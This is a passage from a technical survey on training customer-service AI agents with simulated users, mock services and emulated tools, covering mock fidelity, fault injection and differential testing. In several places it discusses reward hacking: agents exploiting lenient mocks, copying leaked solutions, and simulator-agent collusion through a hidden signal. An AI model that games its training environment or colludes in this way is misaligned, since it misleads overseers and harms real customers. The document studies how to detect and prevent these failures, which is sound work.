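An unconstrained adversary picks the customer with whom the agent currently succeeds least, the one who never identifies her order. The adversary can avoid her by maximising regret, the gap between the best possible success and the agent's own. Her gap is 0, so the adversary instead picks the customer who answers only specific questions, whose gap is 0.40, compared with 0.03 for the remaining customer. The best possible success is unknown in practice, but a developer can estimate it with a stronger agent, or at least discard any customer whom the stronger agent can't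 serve either.

Another constraint is a penalty for unrealistic behaviour, so that the simulator minimises J + λ × distance. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 1.10, 0.55 and 1.00, and the simulator again picks the customer who needs specific questions. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.98, 0.51 and 0.20, and it goes back to picking the impossible customer. The distance measure must also be hard for the simulator to exploit, and UserLM-2.0's fixed classifier failed this requirement.

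A simulator can also track the agent's success rate p and favour customers with a high p(1 − p), the variance of a reward of 0 or 1. This variance peaks at p = 0.5, where more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with only 34% at p = 0.95. However, a customer who changes her mind at random also keeps p near 0.5 whatever the agent does, so this method still needs a check that the task is solvable.

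UserLM-2.0 comes close to this design, but it alternates with a classifier rather than a learning agent. The persona search uses a fixed agent, and *MIMESIS* freezes its simulator before agent training. So none of the three tests whether a simulator and an agent can improve each other.

Training both models together can also lead to collusion if the simulator gets any reward when the agent succeeds. In the simplest form, the simulated customer pastes her entire goal into her first message. UserLM-2.0's coverage reward alone would favour a similar shortcut, which its developers anticipated. More subtly, the two models could develop a private code. The customer might start with "Hi!!" whenever she paid with two cards, and the agent might learn to read this as a signal. Both would earn more reward, but no real customer would know the code. A cross-simulator test would expose it. A purely adversarial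 simulator isn't rewarded for helping the agent in this way, but both kinds of simulator would need a penalty for unnatural language.

### The most realistic user may not be the best teacher

Realism and usefulness for learning are different qualities, but experiments so far rarely separate them. GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS differ in tone, difficulty and variety, so any of these could explain the better results with MIMESIS.

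The masking experiments by Bao and colleagues changed only how much of the simulated customer's replies reached the agent. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with unmasked replies did better than those trained with masked replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across several training stages and masking levels. Its average lead over all 24 was 7.2 points. Gradually increasing the masking didn't help either, but the increase followed a preset schedule and didn't adapt to the agent's success rate. When a prompt warned the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked questions five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate barely changed, so asking too little was not the problem.

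The agent seems to have needed better feedback on when to ask. Bao and colleagues' own method has the agent write down before each turn what the task requires, what is missing and what its last tool calls returned, so that comparable turns can be found in different attempts. Suppose three attempts at the kettle refund reach a point where the agent knows the item but not the email address. One asks for the address and succeeds four turns later, scoring 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The other two repeat a failed search and score 0. The average is 0.27, so training rewards the question and penalizes the repeated searches. Credit assignment mattered more than customer difficulty, since agents trained with this method on clear customers served masked ones at least as well as GRPO agents trained on masked customers.

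A simulator can also depart from realism on purpose, to give the agent more practice with rare behaviour. If 5% of real customers won't give their postcode until they hear why the agent needs it, a faithful simulator produces only about 50 of them in 1,000 episodes. Raising their share to 30% gives the agent six times as much practice with them, but it also changes how much each behaviour is rewarded. Suppose that explaining the request at the start raises success with these customers from 60% to 90%, but lowers it with everyone else from 90% to 87% because the message is longer. Explaining then lowers overall success by 1.35 percentage points at the real share but raises it by 6.9 points at the training share, so the agent learns to explain even though this makes the real service slightly worse.

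The developer can correct for this by weighting each episode by that type of customer's share of real customers divided by its share of training episodes. The weight is 1/6 for the guarded customers and 1.36 for the others. It has to multiply the advantage rather than the reward, because GRPO's normalisation would cancel out a weight on the reward if all the attempts in a group face the same customer.

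## What goes wrong with hand-written mock services?

A mock service runs on fixed code, so it makes its mistakes consistently. An agent that comes across one during training can rely on it in every later episode.

Most mocks copy a service's interface well, since developers can usually find the calls, their parameters and the structure of the responses in the documentation. The service's behaviour is harder to copy. A real payments service validates the values in a call, checks permissions, updates its records and triggers side effects such as a confirmation email. It may respond slowly, limit the number of calls, complete only part of a batch, recognise a repeated request or split a long list into pages. Other people and programs also change its data in the meantime.

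If a mock service leaves out any of these, some careless habit goes unpenalized. The table pairs each omission with the habit it allows, using the refund desk as the example. These pairings follow from the incentives, and researchers have measured few of them.

| What the mock leaves out | Habit this rewards | Cost on a real service |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of amounts and references | Guessing values instead of looking them up | Rejected calls, or a refund on another customer's payment |
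| Permissions | Opening any order without checking who is asking | One customer's data shown to another |
| State changes that later lookups show | Never confirming that an action worked | Failed refunds reported as complete |
| Side effects | Cancelling and redoing an action to fix a detail | Several contradictory emails, or a second fee |
| Delays | Treating "pending" as a failure, or as money received | Repeated refunds, or a false promise |
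| Rate limits | Trying order numbers one after another | A blocked account |
| Partial failure | Reading only the overall status of a batch | Some customers never get their money |
| Detection of duplicate requests | Repeating a call after any unclear response | Money paid twice |
| Pagination | Assuming that the first page lists every order | Customers turned away because their order is on page two |
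| Changes made by others | Acting on an old lookup | A refund that a colleague has already made |

### A mock that accepts two refunds

The core of the shop's mock might look like this:

```
def refund(payment_id, amount):
    if payment_id in payments:
        payments[payment_id]["refunded"] = amount
    return {"status": "success"}
```

A second refund overwrites the first, so the table still shows one refund of $60 and the end-state check passes. A refund on a payment that doesn't exist changes nothing and also returns "success". The function never checks the delivery date.

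Suppose an agent sends the refund twice as a precaution. In the mock, it still earns the full reward. If the customer paid $60, the real payment service would probably refuse the second refund with an error the agent has never seen. If she bought two kettles in a single payment of $120, the second refund may go through, and the shop loses $60. Payment services commonly accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request, but an agent has no reason to learn to use one in a mock where repeats are harmless.

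The agent can guess identifiers just as easily. If the script that filled the mock with test data gave order 1042 the payment reference pay_1042, the agent can guess the reference from the order number and skip the payment lookup. A guess that matches no payment changes nothing in the table, so the agent can guess again.

Skipping steps can even raise the success rate. Suppose each call has a 2% risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. A careful agent makes five calls: it finds the order, checks the delivery date, looks up the payment, sends the refund and confirms it. It succeeds 0.98⁵ = 90% of the time. An agent that only finds the order and sends the refund with a guessed reference succeeds 0.98² = 96% of the time, provided its guesses fit the test data. GRPO will favour the shorter route even if the reward doesn't depend on speed. The date check raises the success rate only if more than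 about 2% of the training tasks involve an order that is too old for a refund, so if developers generate only refunds that ought to succeed, the agent does better by never checking.

### Compiling the service rules into the database

Storing every refund as its own row would let the end-state check detect the duplicates. *LOGIGEN* goes further by making the database enforce the service rules. A language model expands a short description of a business into a rules document, then translates the document into tables and triggers. A trigger is a small program that the database runs whenever something writes to a table. Some triggers run before the write and abort it if it breaks a rule. Others run afterwards and do bookkeeping, such as updating a quota or creating an approval request. A second model checks each stage against the one before, and the code must run without errors. The rules, tables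 and triggers for one environment cost ¥1.22 in model calls on average.

Developers more often put such checks in the function behind each tool, where they can easily forget one. A trigger covers every write to its table, whichever tool made it. At the refund desk, a trigger could add up the refunds on a payment and abort any write that would take the total above the amount paid. The agent would then receive a structured error with a code, a message, the violated rule and a hint.

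*LOGIGEN* also starts episodes close to the limits. If a rule allows N bookings, the database begins with N − 1. The shop could likewise use orders delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago, so that the agent would benefit from checking the date.

After training in these environments, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7%. However, no comparison isolates the contribution of the triggers, and a version trained only to imitate successful episodes, without reinforcement learning, reached 77.5%.

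Generated triggers can also have gaps. One of *LOGIGEN*'s examples is a corporate travel desk whose rules forbid cancelling a booking twice. A trigger checks the refund amount when a booking's status changes to "cancelled", but none of the printed triggers stops an agent from changing the amount afterwards. The refund also depends on the cancellation time, which the agent enters, whereas a real booking system would normally use its own clock. An exact end-state check limits the damage, because a wrong refund won't match the expected data.

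### Mocks that refuse too much or explain too much

Adding more rules to a mock can also mislead an agent. The shop's payments company doesn't enforce the shop's 30-day refund limit. If the mock does, an agent can send every refund without checking the date and let the mock refuse the late ones. The final data are correct, so the agent scores 1, but the real company would pay every late refund. A safer design is for the mock to enforce only what the real service enforces, and for the reward to cover the shop's own rules.

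A strict mock can also penalize caution. In the travel example, flights above a certain cost need a manager's approval. If the agent marks a cheap flight as needing approval, a trigger rejects the booking. A real travel desk might process the unnecessary request, but an agent trained on the mock learns not to ask when it is unsure.

The error message for that mistake also names the approval status that the agent should have set, and the message for a miscalculated flight refund includes the correct amount. An agent can therefore enter any number, copy the right one from the error and finish with perfect data without learning the refund rule. A real service that accepts any amount up to the original payment would pay out the agent's first guess.

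*LOGIGEN* penalises each violation, but the penalty may be too small to stop this. It adjusts GRPO's advantage for the turn in which the violation occurred:

advantage of the rejected call = advantage of the whole attempt − λ

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73. With a penalty λ of 0.5, a rejected guess in a successful attempt still gets +1.23, so training makes the guess more likely. Only a λ above 1.73 would make it less likely, and a penalty that large could discourage the agent from trying anything the service might refuse. If the mock returns the same error as the real service, the error does not reveal the answer, though a weak agent may then need more attempts to learn from its mistakes.

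### Injecting faults

An agent can't learn to handle failures from a mock that never fails, so developers make mocks fail on purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents with seven kinds of fault. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, internal server errors 25%, rate-limit errors 20% and connection failures 15%. The remaining 10% are truncated, malformed or empty responses.

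Nine in ten of these faults therefore come with an explicit error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls such faults loud, and uses "quiet" for faults that an agent must infer, such as corrupted data. Quiet faults may deserve a larger share. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong tool output. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) bases its faults on problems that developers reported on GitHub, which is some evidence that they occur in practice.

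Faults also differ in whether a retry helps. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies a temporary rate limit as recoverable and an account suspension as unrecoverable. If every injected fault clears on the second try, an agent learns to retry after any error, even when the service has suspended its account.

Adding timeouts to the shop's mock would make matters worse as long as the mock overwrites duplicate refunds. Resending the refund after a timeout would always work, so training would reward a habit that pays real customers twice. A timeout can occur before or after the service records the refund, and the agent sees the same error either way, so it should look up the payment before trying again.

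The mock can teach an agent to look up the payment before retrying a refund that timed out, if it keeps every refund as a separate row and sometimes times out after recording one. Suppose looking up the payment first leads to success 97% of the time. If 10% of timeouts come after the refund is recorded, an immediate retry duplicates the refund in those cases and so succeeds at most 90% of the time, and training favours the lookup. If timeouts only ever come before the refund is recorded, an immediate retry can succeed every time, and training favours retrying immediately.

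The lookup must also return the true state. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and outcome can differ in whether a later tool call revealed the true state in time. If the payment lookup is also out of date, the agent can only guess, and its reward depends on luck.

Developers also need to record which faults occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of its trials, because it was triggered only when the agent called that tool. Counting the other 29% would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

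### Training with noisy tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, add disturbances to users and tools during training itself. A language model alters some tool responses so that they report a failure, are cut short, contain wrong information or include irrelevant details. In their formulation, the tool runs before the model alters its response, so an error can follow an action that took effect, which is the kind of timeout the shop's mock needs.

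The method adds noise to at most half of the attempts at each task. Once a kind of noise lowers the success rate by less than five percentage points, the method makes it more frequent and more severe.

Noisy attempts fail more often through no fault of the agent, so Chen and colleagues calculate advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy ones does. If all eight were grouped together, every success would get an advantage of +1. With separate groups, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success gets +0.58, so the agent learns most from the attempt that coped with the noise.

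Their method builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and they compared it with GSPO trained without noise. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench tasks with simulated noise.

| Model | Tasks | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Telecom | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 43.2% |
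| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 39.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Telecom | 39.3% | 43.4% |

The agents became more robust and also improved on the ordinary benchmarks. But the training added noise to the simulated users and the tools together, so these figures don't show how much the tool noise contributed. They also don't show whether the agents would handle the faults of a live service better.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes the same idea at a much larger scale. Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model in over 10,000 environments and gradually increased the noise. Compared with training without noise, this substantially improved results under noisy conditions and gave similar or slightly better results on standard benchmarks.

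### Is an accurate interface enough?

Much of this repair work may be unnecessary if the argument in *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is right. *ClawEnvKit* generates tasks for assistants such as OpenClaw, which can operate a person's email, calendar and other applications. The tasks run on mock services with the same endpoints, parameters and response structures as the real ones. Li, Li and colleagues argue that the skills an agent needs are choosing tools, filling in parameters, recovering from errors and coordinating steps, and that these depend on the interface rather than the code behind it. On this view, an agent that sends an email correctly through the mock has shown the same ability as one that uses Gmail. Faults injected into 25% of calls are meant to make failures to recover count as real weaknesses of the agent.

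This is right about one important class of errors, wrong parameter names, which a mock with an accurate interface is enough to catch. Li and colleagues examined 52 attempts that made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, and in 43 of them the agent had used a wrong parameter name. None of the 52 was a valid alternative solution that the grading had penalised.

But checking only low scores can't reveal a mock that is too lenient, because an agent that benefits from leniency scores well and is left out of the sample. Li and colleagues also cite the similarity of scores on their 1,040-task benchmark and its 104-task version, which they say differ by less than 2%. Both versions use the same mocks, so they would share any bias. The scores also aren't always that close, since MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on one and 51.4 on the other.

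The argument leaves out details that the interface may not specify. In the refund example, a corrected mock could take the same parameters and return the same responses as the faulty one. The interface specifies how to request a refund, but not necessarily whether a repeated request pays out again, whether a timeout means nothing happened, or whether a colleague has already dealt with the order.

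The injected faults do little to fill this gap. Of the affected calls, 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds, so only 17.5% of all calls return an error. An agent counts as having recovered if the same action succeeds on a retry within the next five log entries, and every model tested scored 100%. This measure rewards retrying and can't detect when a retry repeats an action that had already taken effect.

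One of the tasks asks the agent to email a reminder to each external attendee of an upcoming meeting. The rule-based checks, worth 60% of the completion score, look for calls to the calendar, contacts and email services and for certain names in the final summary. An agent that sent every reminder twice would still pass all of these checks, so only the language-model judge could penalize the mistake.

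Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may fail on real services if it has learned to exploit the mock's predictable responses. Their mocks are probably adequate for teaching an agent to form a valid call, but much less suited to teaching it when a call is safe to make or repeat. The behaviour the mocks lack has to be found by comparing them with the live service.

### How often do agents exploit such faults?

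Most documented cases from training come from programming. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model in a coding environment copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder instead of writing its own. On a benchmark task, it retrieved the official fix from the project's version history. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files from changes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar behaviour. Its developers screened for exploits and found many that they had not seen in training and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

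Reinforcement learning seems to make such behaviour more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tool-use tasks and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was produced by reinforcement learning, exploited flaws substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants bugs in an environment's code and detects when an agent uses them, but it evaluates existing agents instead of training new ones.

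Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that trains one agent on a faulty mock service and another on a corrected version, then compares their habits. The coding cases also don't show how quickly a refund agent would learn to skip a date check, because finding a leaked solution is a different kind of shortcut.

*SimHack* (2026) trains models on programming problems where an attempt earns full reward by passing either the complete tests or a weaker check, which in one version the model can write itself. The complete tests distinguish genuine solutions from exploits, and the researchers measure the rate of each before training begins. The shop could adapt this design by running every refund call on both a faulty mock and a corrected one, showing the agent only the faulty mock's responses, and giving the reward if either mock ends in the right state. The share of rewarded attempts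 that pass only on the faulty mock would show how much the agent depends on the bug, and tracking that share during training would show whether the dependence grows.

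## How is a mock service checked against the real one?

To correct its mock payments service, the shop first has to find out where the mock differs from the real service. It can send the same requests to both and compare the results.

### Record and replay

The simplest method is to record the real service and test the mock against the recording.

1. On a test account, a script creates a $60 payment, refunds it and looks it up. It saves each request and response as a recorded exchange.
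2. The script removes secrets such as API keys and card numbers. It gives each value the same placeholder everywhere, so a reference returned by one call still matches the reference sent in the next.
3. It normalises values that change from run to run. The first refund identifier becomes "refund-1", the next new one becomes "refund-2", and times become offsets from the start.
4. Developers load the same starting data into the mock, send the same requests and compare the normalised responses.

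Normalisation can hide faults if it discards too much. Suppose the shop sends a refund request twice with the same idempotency key. A service that recognises the repeat may return the original refund's identifier, while one that issues a second refund returns a new identifier. If the script replaced every identifier with "ID", the two services' responses would look the same.

Replaying requests one at a time can also hide faults. The table shows the double refund for a $60 payment and a $120 payment that covers two kettles, assuming the real service refuses to refund more than the customer paid.

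| Request | $60 payment, real | $60 payment, mock | $120 payment, real | $120 payment, mock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Refund $60 again | Error | Success | Success | Success |
| Look up the total refunded | $60 | $60 | $120 | $60 |

The two refund requests are identical, so if each runs on fresh data, both services accept it and the test passes. The fault appears only when the requests run in sequence. With the $60 payment, the real service returns an error for the second refund, while the mock accepts it. With the $120 payment, both services accept both refunds, and only the lookup shows that the mock has lost one. The test has to compare the values in the two lookup responses, because their fields and types are the same.

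Some developers use the recorded responses as the mock itself. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on simulating the services a program depends on, describes recordings as fast and deterministic but limited when a test goes beyond them. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording and replaying agent runs, by default refuses a call that has no recorded response instead of approximating one, so it doesn't answer a second refund request with the first one's receipt. But an agent in training makes many unrecorded requests, and each refusal would end an episode, so recordings work better as a reference for the mock than as a replacement for it.

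### Differential testing

A differential test sends newly generated sequences of requests to both services. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark built on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, define what such a test is looking for. They write a service as a function

f(r, S) = (S′, O)

which takes a request r and the current data S, and produces new data S′ and a response O. A replica f̂ is equivalent to the real service over a set of requests R* if f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every r in R* and every S. Any sequence of those requests then gets the same responses from both, because each request leaves both services with the same data for the next one.

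A tester can see the real service's response O but not its data S′. After the second refund on the $120 payment, the mock and the real service return the same response but hold different data. The test therefore needs to follow each change with lookups that would reveal a difference in the data.

For the refund desk, a program would create the same payments in the mock and the real service, send the same sequence of requests to each, and compare status codes, fields, types and values after every step. When it finds a difference, it drops requests one at a time for as long as the difference remains. A long sequence that exposes the double refund shrinks to two refunds and perhaps a lookup, so the developers can see what to fix.

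Purely random sequences rarely find this fault. If each sequence has five requests, chosen from 10 kinds of request and 20 payments, about 0.5% of sequences refund the same payment twice. A generator that repeats every change finds the fault with its first refund. Similar rules are worth writing for each likely omission, including the handling of amounts just above a limit and lists that run to a second page.

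Pysklo and colleagues aim to make their replicas equivalent to the production services only for the requests that their 224 tasks use, which cover 108 endpoints. They report testing the replicas against those services and probing edge cases. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but training can lead an agent to prefer requests that nobody expected. They also treat notifications and other internal side effects as irrelevant because the agent can't see them, but a customer would notice two contradictory refund emails.

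The software company StrongDM also tests its replicas against the live services "until we stop finding behavioral differences", but gives no figures. The replicas, which it calls the *Digital Twin Universe*, cover Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services. StrongDM uses them to test its own software. That software manages user permissions across connected services, according to Willison, a software developer who saw a demonstration.

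The confidence this rule provides depends on the number and kind of tests. If the mock and the real service differed on 1% of sequences, they would still agree on all of 300 random sequences about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So 300 agreements are good evidence that the two differ on fewer than 1% of sequences drawn in the same way, but they don't show whether the two match on sequences that the generator rarely produces.

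### ClawsBench's conformance tests

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in unusual detail. Its five mock services, built for testing agents on office tasks, accept 198 kinds of request, or routes. Of these, 189 correspond to methods of the real services and 9 were added for the agent's convenience.

The researchers used scripts to record exchanges from real accounts. They then compared the mocks' responses with the recordings at every level of nesting, checking field names, value types, how empty lists were represented and the side effects of changes. They turned the results into automated conformance tests and kept a log of behaviours of the real services that surprised them.

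| Service | Methods implemented | Recorded exchanges | Conformance tests | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

Coverage is uneven across services, with Slack accounting for almost half of the tests. Gmail has 62 implemented methods but only 33 recordings, so at least 29 methods have no recording of their own. At least 7 Calendar methods also lack one. The number of methods is a poor guide to how much needs checking, since Docs has only three but produced the most quirks.

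The comparison revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug, listed here from most to least frequent.

| Bug | How the mock differed from the real service |
|---|---|
| Too much returned after a change | It returned the whole object instead of a few fields |
| Null instead of absent | It returned an empty field as null instead of omitting it |
| Format ignored | It missed that the fields depend on the requested format |
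| Empty lists | It represented an empty collection differently |
| Default values | It returned fields that the real service omits when they have default values |
| Too much detail in lists | It gave each item in a list the full detail of a single lookup |
| Subtypes ignored | It missed differences between, for example, system labels and user labels |
| Missing defaults | It lacked items that every real account contains |
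| Nesting | It flattened or left out inner fields |
| Wrong side effects | It changed the data according to the wrong rules |
| Static values | It stored values that the real service calculates |

Eight of the eleven concern the form of a response. These can matter to agents that write scripts, as ClawsBench's agents can, because a script that reads a field will fail if the real service omits it. A mock that returns the whole object after a change also lets the agent skip a lookup it would need with the real service.

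Wrong side effects, such as the double refund, rank tenth. They may have been rare, but the tests may also have been less likely to find them. The automated tests mainly check whether responses have the same structure, and a structural test would pass the lookup that reports $60 instead of $120.

The researchers fixed all 11 kinds of bug before testing agents, but knowingly left two deviations. The Calendar mock always includes two fields about an event's creator and organiser that the real service sometimes omits, though no ClawsBench score depends on them. The Docs mock accepts requests for comments and permissions at its own addresses, whereas Google handles them through Drive. An agent trained on these mocks could learn to rely on the Calendar fields, or to send comment requests to an address that doesn't exist in the real service.

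Another difference, a warning from the mocks that authentication was disabled, did affect the results. When GPT-5.4 ran in the OpenClaw agent software, it stopped because of this warning in 39 runs across 21 tasks. In OpenAI's Codex software, it continued despite the same warning.

The mocks also leave out rate limits, delays and simultaneous access by others. Li, Choe and colleagues say they cannot confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. The recordings made the mocks more accurate, but nobody has measured how much that helps an agent.

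### CUA-Gym's written specifications

*CUA-Gym* uses language models to build and test its 94 clones of web applications. A planning agent researches the real application on the web, collects screenshots and writes a specification of its features, data and page layout. A second agent writes the code. A third operates the clone in a browser, tries every interactive element and reports discrepancies to the second. They repeat this until no serious problems remain or the allotted rounds run out. The developers exclude clones that still have serious problems, unless a manual review resolves them.

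The testing agent compares the clone with the specification and any available screenshots, not with the real application running, so its check is weaker than ClawsBench's. If a payments service refuses a second refund but the planning agent lacks this information, it leaves the rule out of the specification. The coding agent then builds a refund button that always works, and the testing agent confirms that the button works as specified. A screenshot wouldn't reveal the error because it can't show what a second click would do.

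*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in production, makes a similar distinction. Tests on fixed data with a substitute agent can show only that the environment is internally consistent. A small run with the real model and tools gives evidence about the parts it used, and a full run on a fixed set of scenarios supports acceptance for those scenarios. CUA-Gym's loop mainly establishes internal consistency.

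CUA-Gym also departs from the real applications on purpose. It removes sign-in, uses invented data, and replaces functions that need a network, such as payment processing, with fixed responses. Its Slack clone has no notifications or workspace-wide administrator rules.

Agents' success rates nevertheless rose after training on CUA-Gym's tasks, as shown below. OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark of computer tasks, mostly in desktop applications, and WebArena is a set of tasks on cloned websites that the agents did not see in training.

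| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Training started by imitating 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks. The full task collection covers 16 desktop applications as well as the clones, so the larger gains on OSWorld-Verified may have little to do with the clones. The WebArena gains of 2.0 to 3.7 points are better evidence that skills learned on one set of web clones carry over to another. But WebArena's sites are also clones, and no experiment compares accurate clones with less accurate ones.

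In a separate experiment, an agent trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts scored modestly higher on OSWorld-Verified when the attempts came from 80 environments instead of 10. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to build many approximate clones than to perfect a few, but the experiment doesn't settle this because it didn't vary the environments' accuracy.

### When the live service changes

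An accurate mock can become outdated when the real service changes. *Lessons Learned from Building Edge Software System Testbeds* (2024) describes a tool that depended on Amazon's cloud services. When its developers built a new version two years later, they had to update or replace most of the Amazon-specific code because the interfaces had changed so much. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents with simulated tools, had to keep realigning the tools' formats, examples and authentication with its live systems. These tools return invented responses in the correct format, so Nubank's simulation doesn't test the real systems' stored data or side effects.

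Contract tests are an easy way to notice when the real service changes. Each test checks one behaviour that the mock relies on, and developers run it regularly on both the mock and the real service. The shop might test that, after a full refund, another refund returns an error and the total stays the same. If the mock fails, it needs fixing. If the real service fails a test it used to pass, the service has probably changed, and the shop should correct the mock before training continues.

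A contract test covers only behaviour that someone thought to write down. Scheduled re-recording is broader, because it repeats the original capture and compares the new recording with the old one. ClawsBench makes re-recording easy by putting capture and validation in a single command. Its recordings date from 19 to 27 March 2026, within two weeks of the evaluation, but anyone who trains an agent on the mocks months later should run the command again.

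*ClawEnvKit* (Li and colleagues) describes changing interfaces and authentication as the main remaining gaps between mock and real services, and argues that neither affects core tool-use skills. This is plausible for a renamed field, since the agent gets an error and can adapt, but a change in behaviour may produce no error. For example, if the payments company cuts the time during which it recognises a repeated refund from 24 hours to one hour, the interface stays the same, but an agent that resends a refund after two hours now pays the customer twice.

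Developers also need to decide what to do when they detect a change during a run. *CARE* stops the run instead of substituting something that still works but behaves differently. In training, this avoids rewarding some of an agent's attempts under different rules from the rest.

### Testing the agent's own requests

All these checks require access to the real service, and some requests are hard to test there. A live refund moves money, so the shop can't record hundreds of them freely. Many payments companies offer a test mode, but this is itself a mock and may skip fraud checks or bank delays. Rate limits also restrict how many sequences a differential test can run.

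Terms of service can also restrict what developers copy or publish. CUA-Gym's developers mark clones of financial, healthcare and government services for extra review, and plan to withhold any whose original service forbids even functional reproduction.

Recordings contain only the requests that someone thought to try, and training leads the agent to send others. Better access would not solve this problem, but the shop could address it by regularly replaying a sample of the agent's own episodes on a real test account.

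For each episode, a program recreates the starting data in the real service and sends it the agent's requests in their original order, replacing the mock's identifiers with the real ones. It compares each response with the mock's and, at the end, looks up everything the agent could have changed. It should stop at the first difference, because the agent chose its later requests after seeing the mock's response and might have chosen others after seeing the real one.

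The replays have to continue throughout training, because a shortcut the agent rarely uses at first can become common. In the earlier order-number example, a sample of 30 episodes taken before training would have a 74% chance of containing no uses of the shortcut, while one taken afterwards would contain about 27.

The replay also limits how far the mock can distort the agent's measured success. Suppose a share δ of the agent's episodes would get a different response or end in different data on the real service. As in the simulation lemma, the reward can change only in those episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

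|expected reward with the real service − expected reward with the mock| ≤ δ

If 300 randomly chosen episodes show no difference, δ is probably below 1%, so the mock probably changes the success rate by less than one percentage point. This estimate applies only to the agent version that produced the episodes and the tasks it attempted. The comparison also doesn't measure errors in the simulated customer or differences between the test account and the live service.

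When the replay finds a difference, the shop can shorten the request sequence, correct the mock and keep the shortened sequence as a contract test. It should also rescore recent episodes that used the same requests, since the agent may have earned rewards for behavior that fails on the real service.

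## Can a language model stand in for the tools?

Writing a mock, recording the real service and correcting the differences takes work for every service an agent uses. A language model can instead emulate the tools using only a prompt that describes each tool and its parameters and gives the episode's starting data, which the agent can't see. When the agent calls a tool, the model reads the prompt and all the calls and responses so far, then writes the next response.

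A language model can simulate services that outsiders can't access. In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that emulates every tool for 382 tasks from 65 fields of work, including customs clearance and nuclear safety. They could also add faults just by extending the emulator's prompt. The average success rate of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 62.6% when the tools sometimes returned error messages, and to 53.4% when they sometimes returned incomplete data without an error.

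In the notation of the differential test, a coded mock computes (S′, O) = f(r, S) and saves the new data S′ for the next request r. An emulated tool in its basic form only samples a response O:

O ~ model(tool description, S₀, earlier requests and responses, r)

S₀ is the data at the start of the episode. The current data don't appear in this formula, so the model has to work them out again at every call.

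### Selling four kettles from a stock of three

Suppose the shop has three kettles in stock, and the customer with the cracked kettle wants a replacement and then three more as gifts. The table shows what can go wrong.

| Agent's call | Coded mock's response | Stock in the mock's database | Emulated tool's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the stock | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send one replacement | Success | 2 | Success |
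| Check the stock again | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sell three | Error, only 2 left | 2 | Success |

The emulator's prompt still gives a stock of three at the third call. To answer correctly, the model must find the earlier sale in the history and subtract it. If it copies the starting figure instead, the shop sells four kettles from a stock of three, though each response looks normal by itself.

An end-state check can't catch this error because the emulator stores no final data. The transcript shows a stock of three followed by a sale of three, so a language model judging it will probably pass the episode. The agent was right to check the stock again, but the check gave it no useful information. Over many such episodes, training gives the agent no incentive to keep checking.

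### From safety testing to training

ToolEmu introduced this kind of emulation in 2023 for safety testing, so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without real consequences. StableToolBench used it to keep a benchmark built on public web services working when those services were unreliable. MirrorAPI trained a model on recorded exchanges to bring its responses closer to those of particular services.

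Later systems used emulated tools for reinforcement learning. ZeroSearch replaced a search engine with a language model. According to Tang and colleagues, it reported that agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter model as the search engine did about as well as those trained with real search, and that agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter model could do better. DreamGym, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, also matched standard training in the original benchmark environments. CM2 gained 8 points on τ²-bench, but this result is harder to interpret because CM2 combined emulated tools with a new kind of judge.

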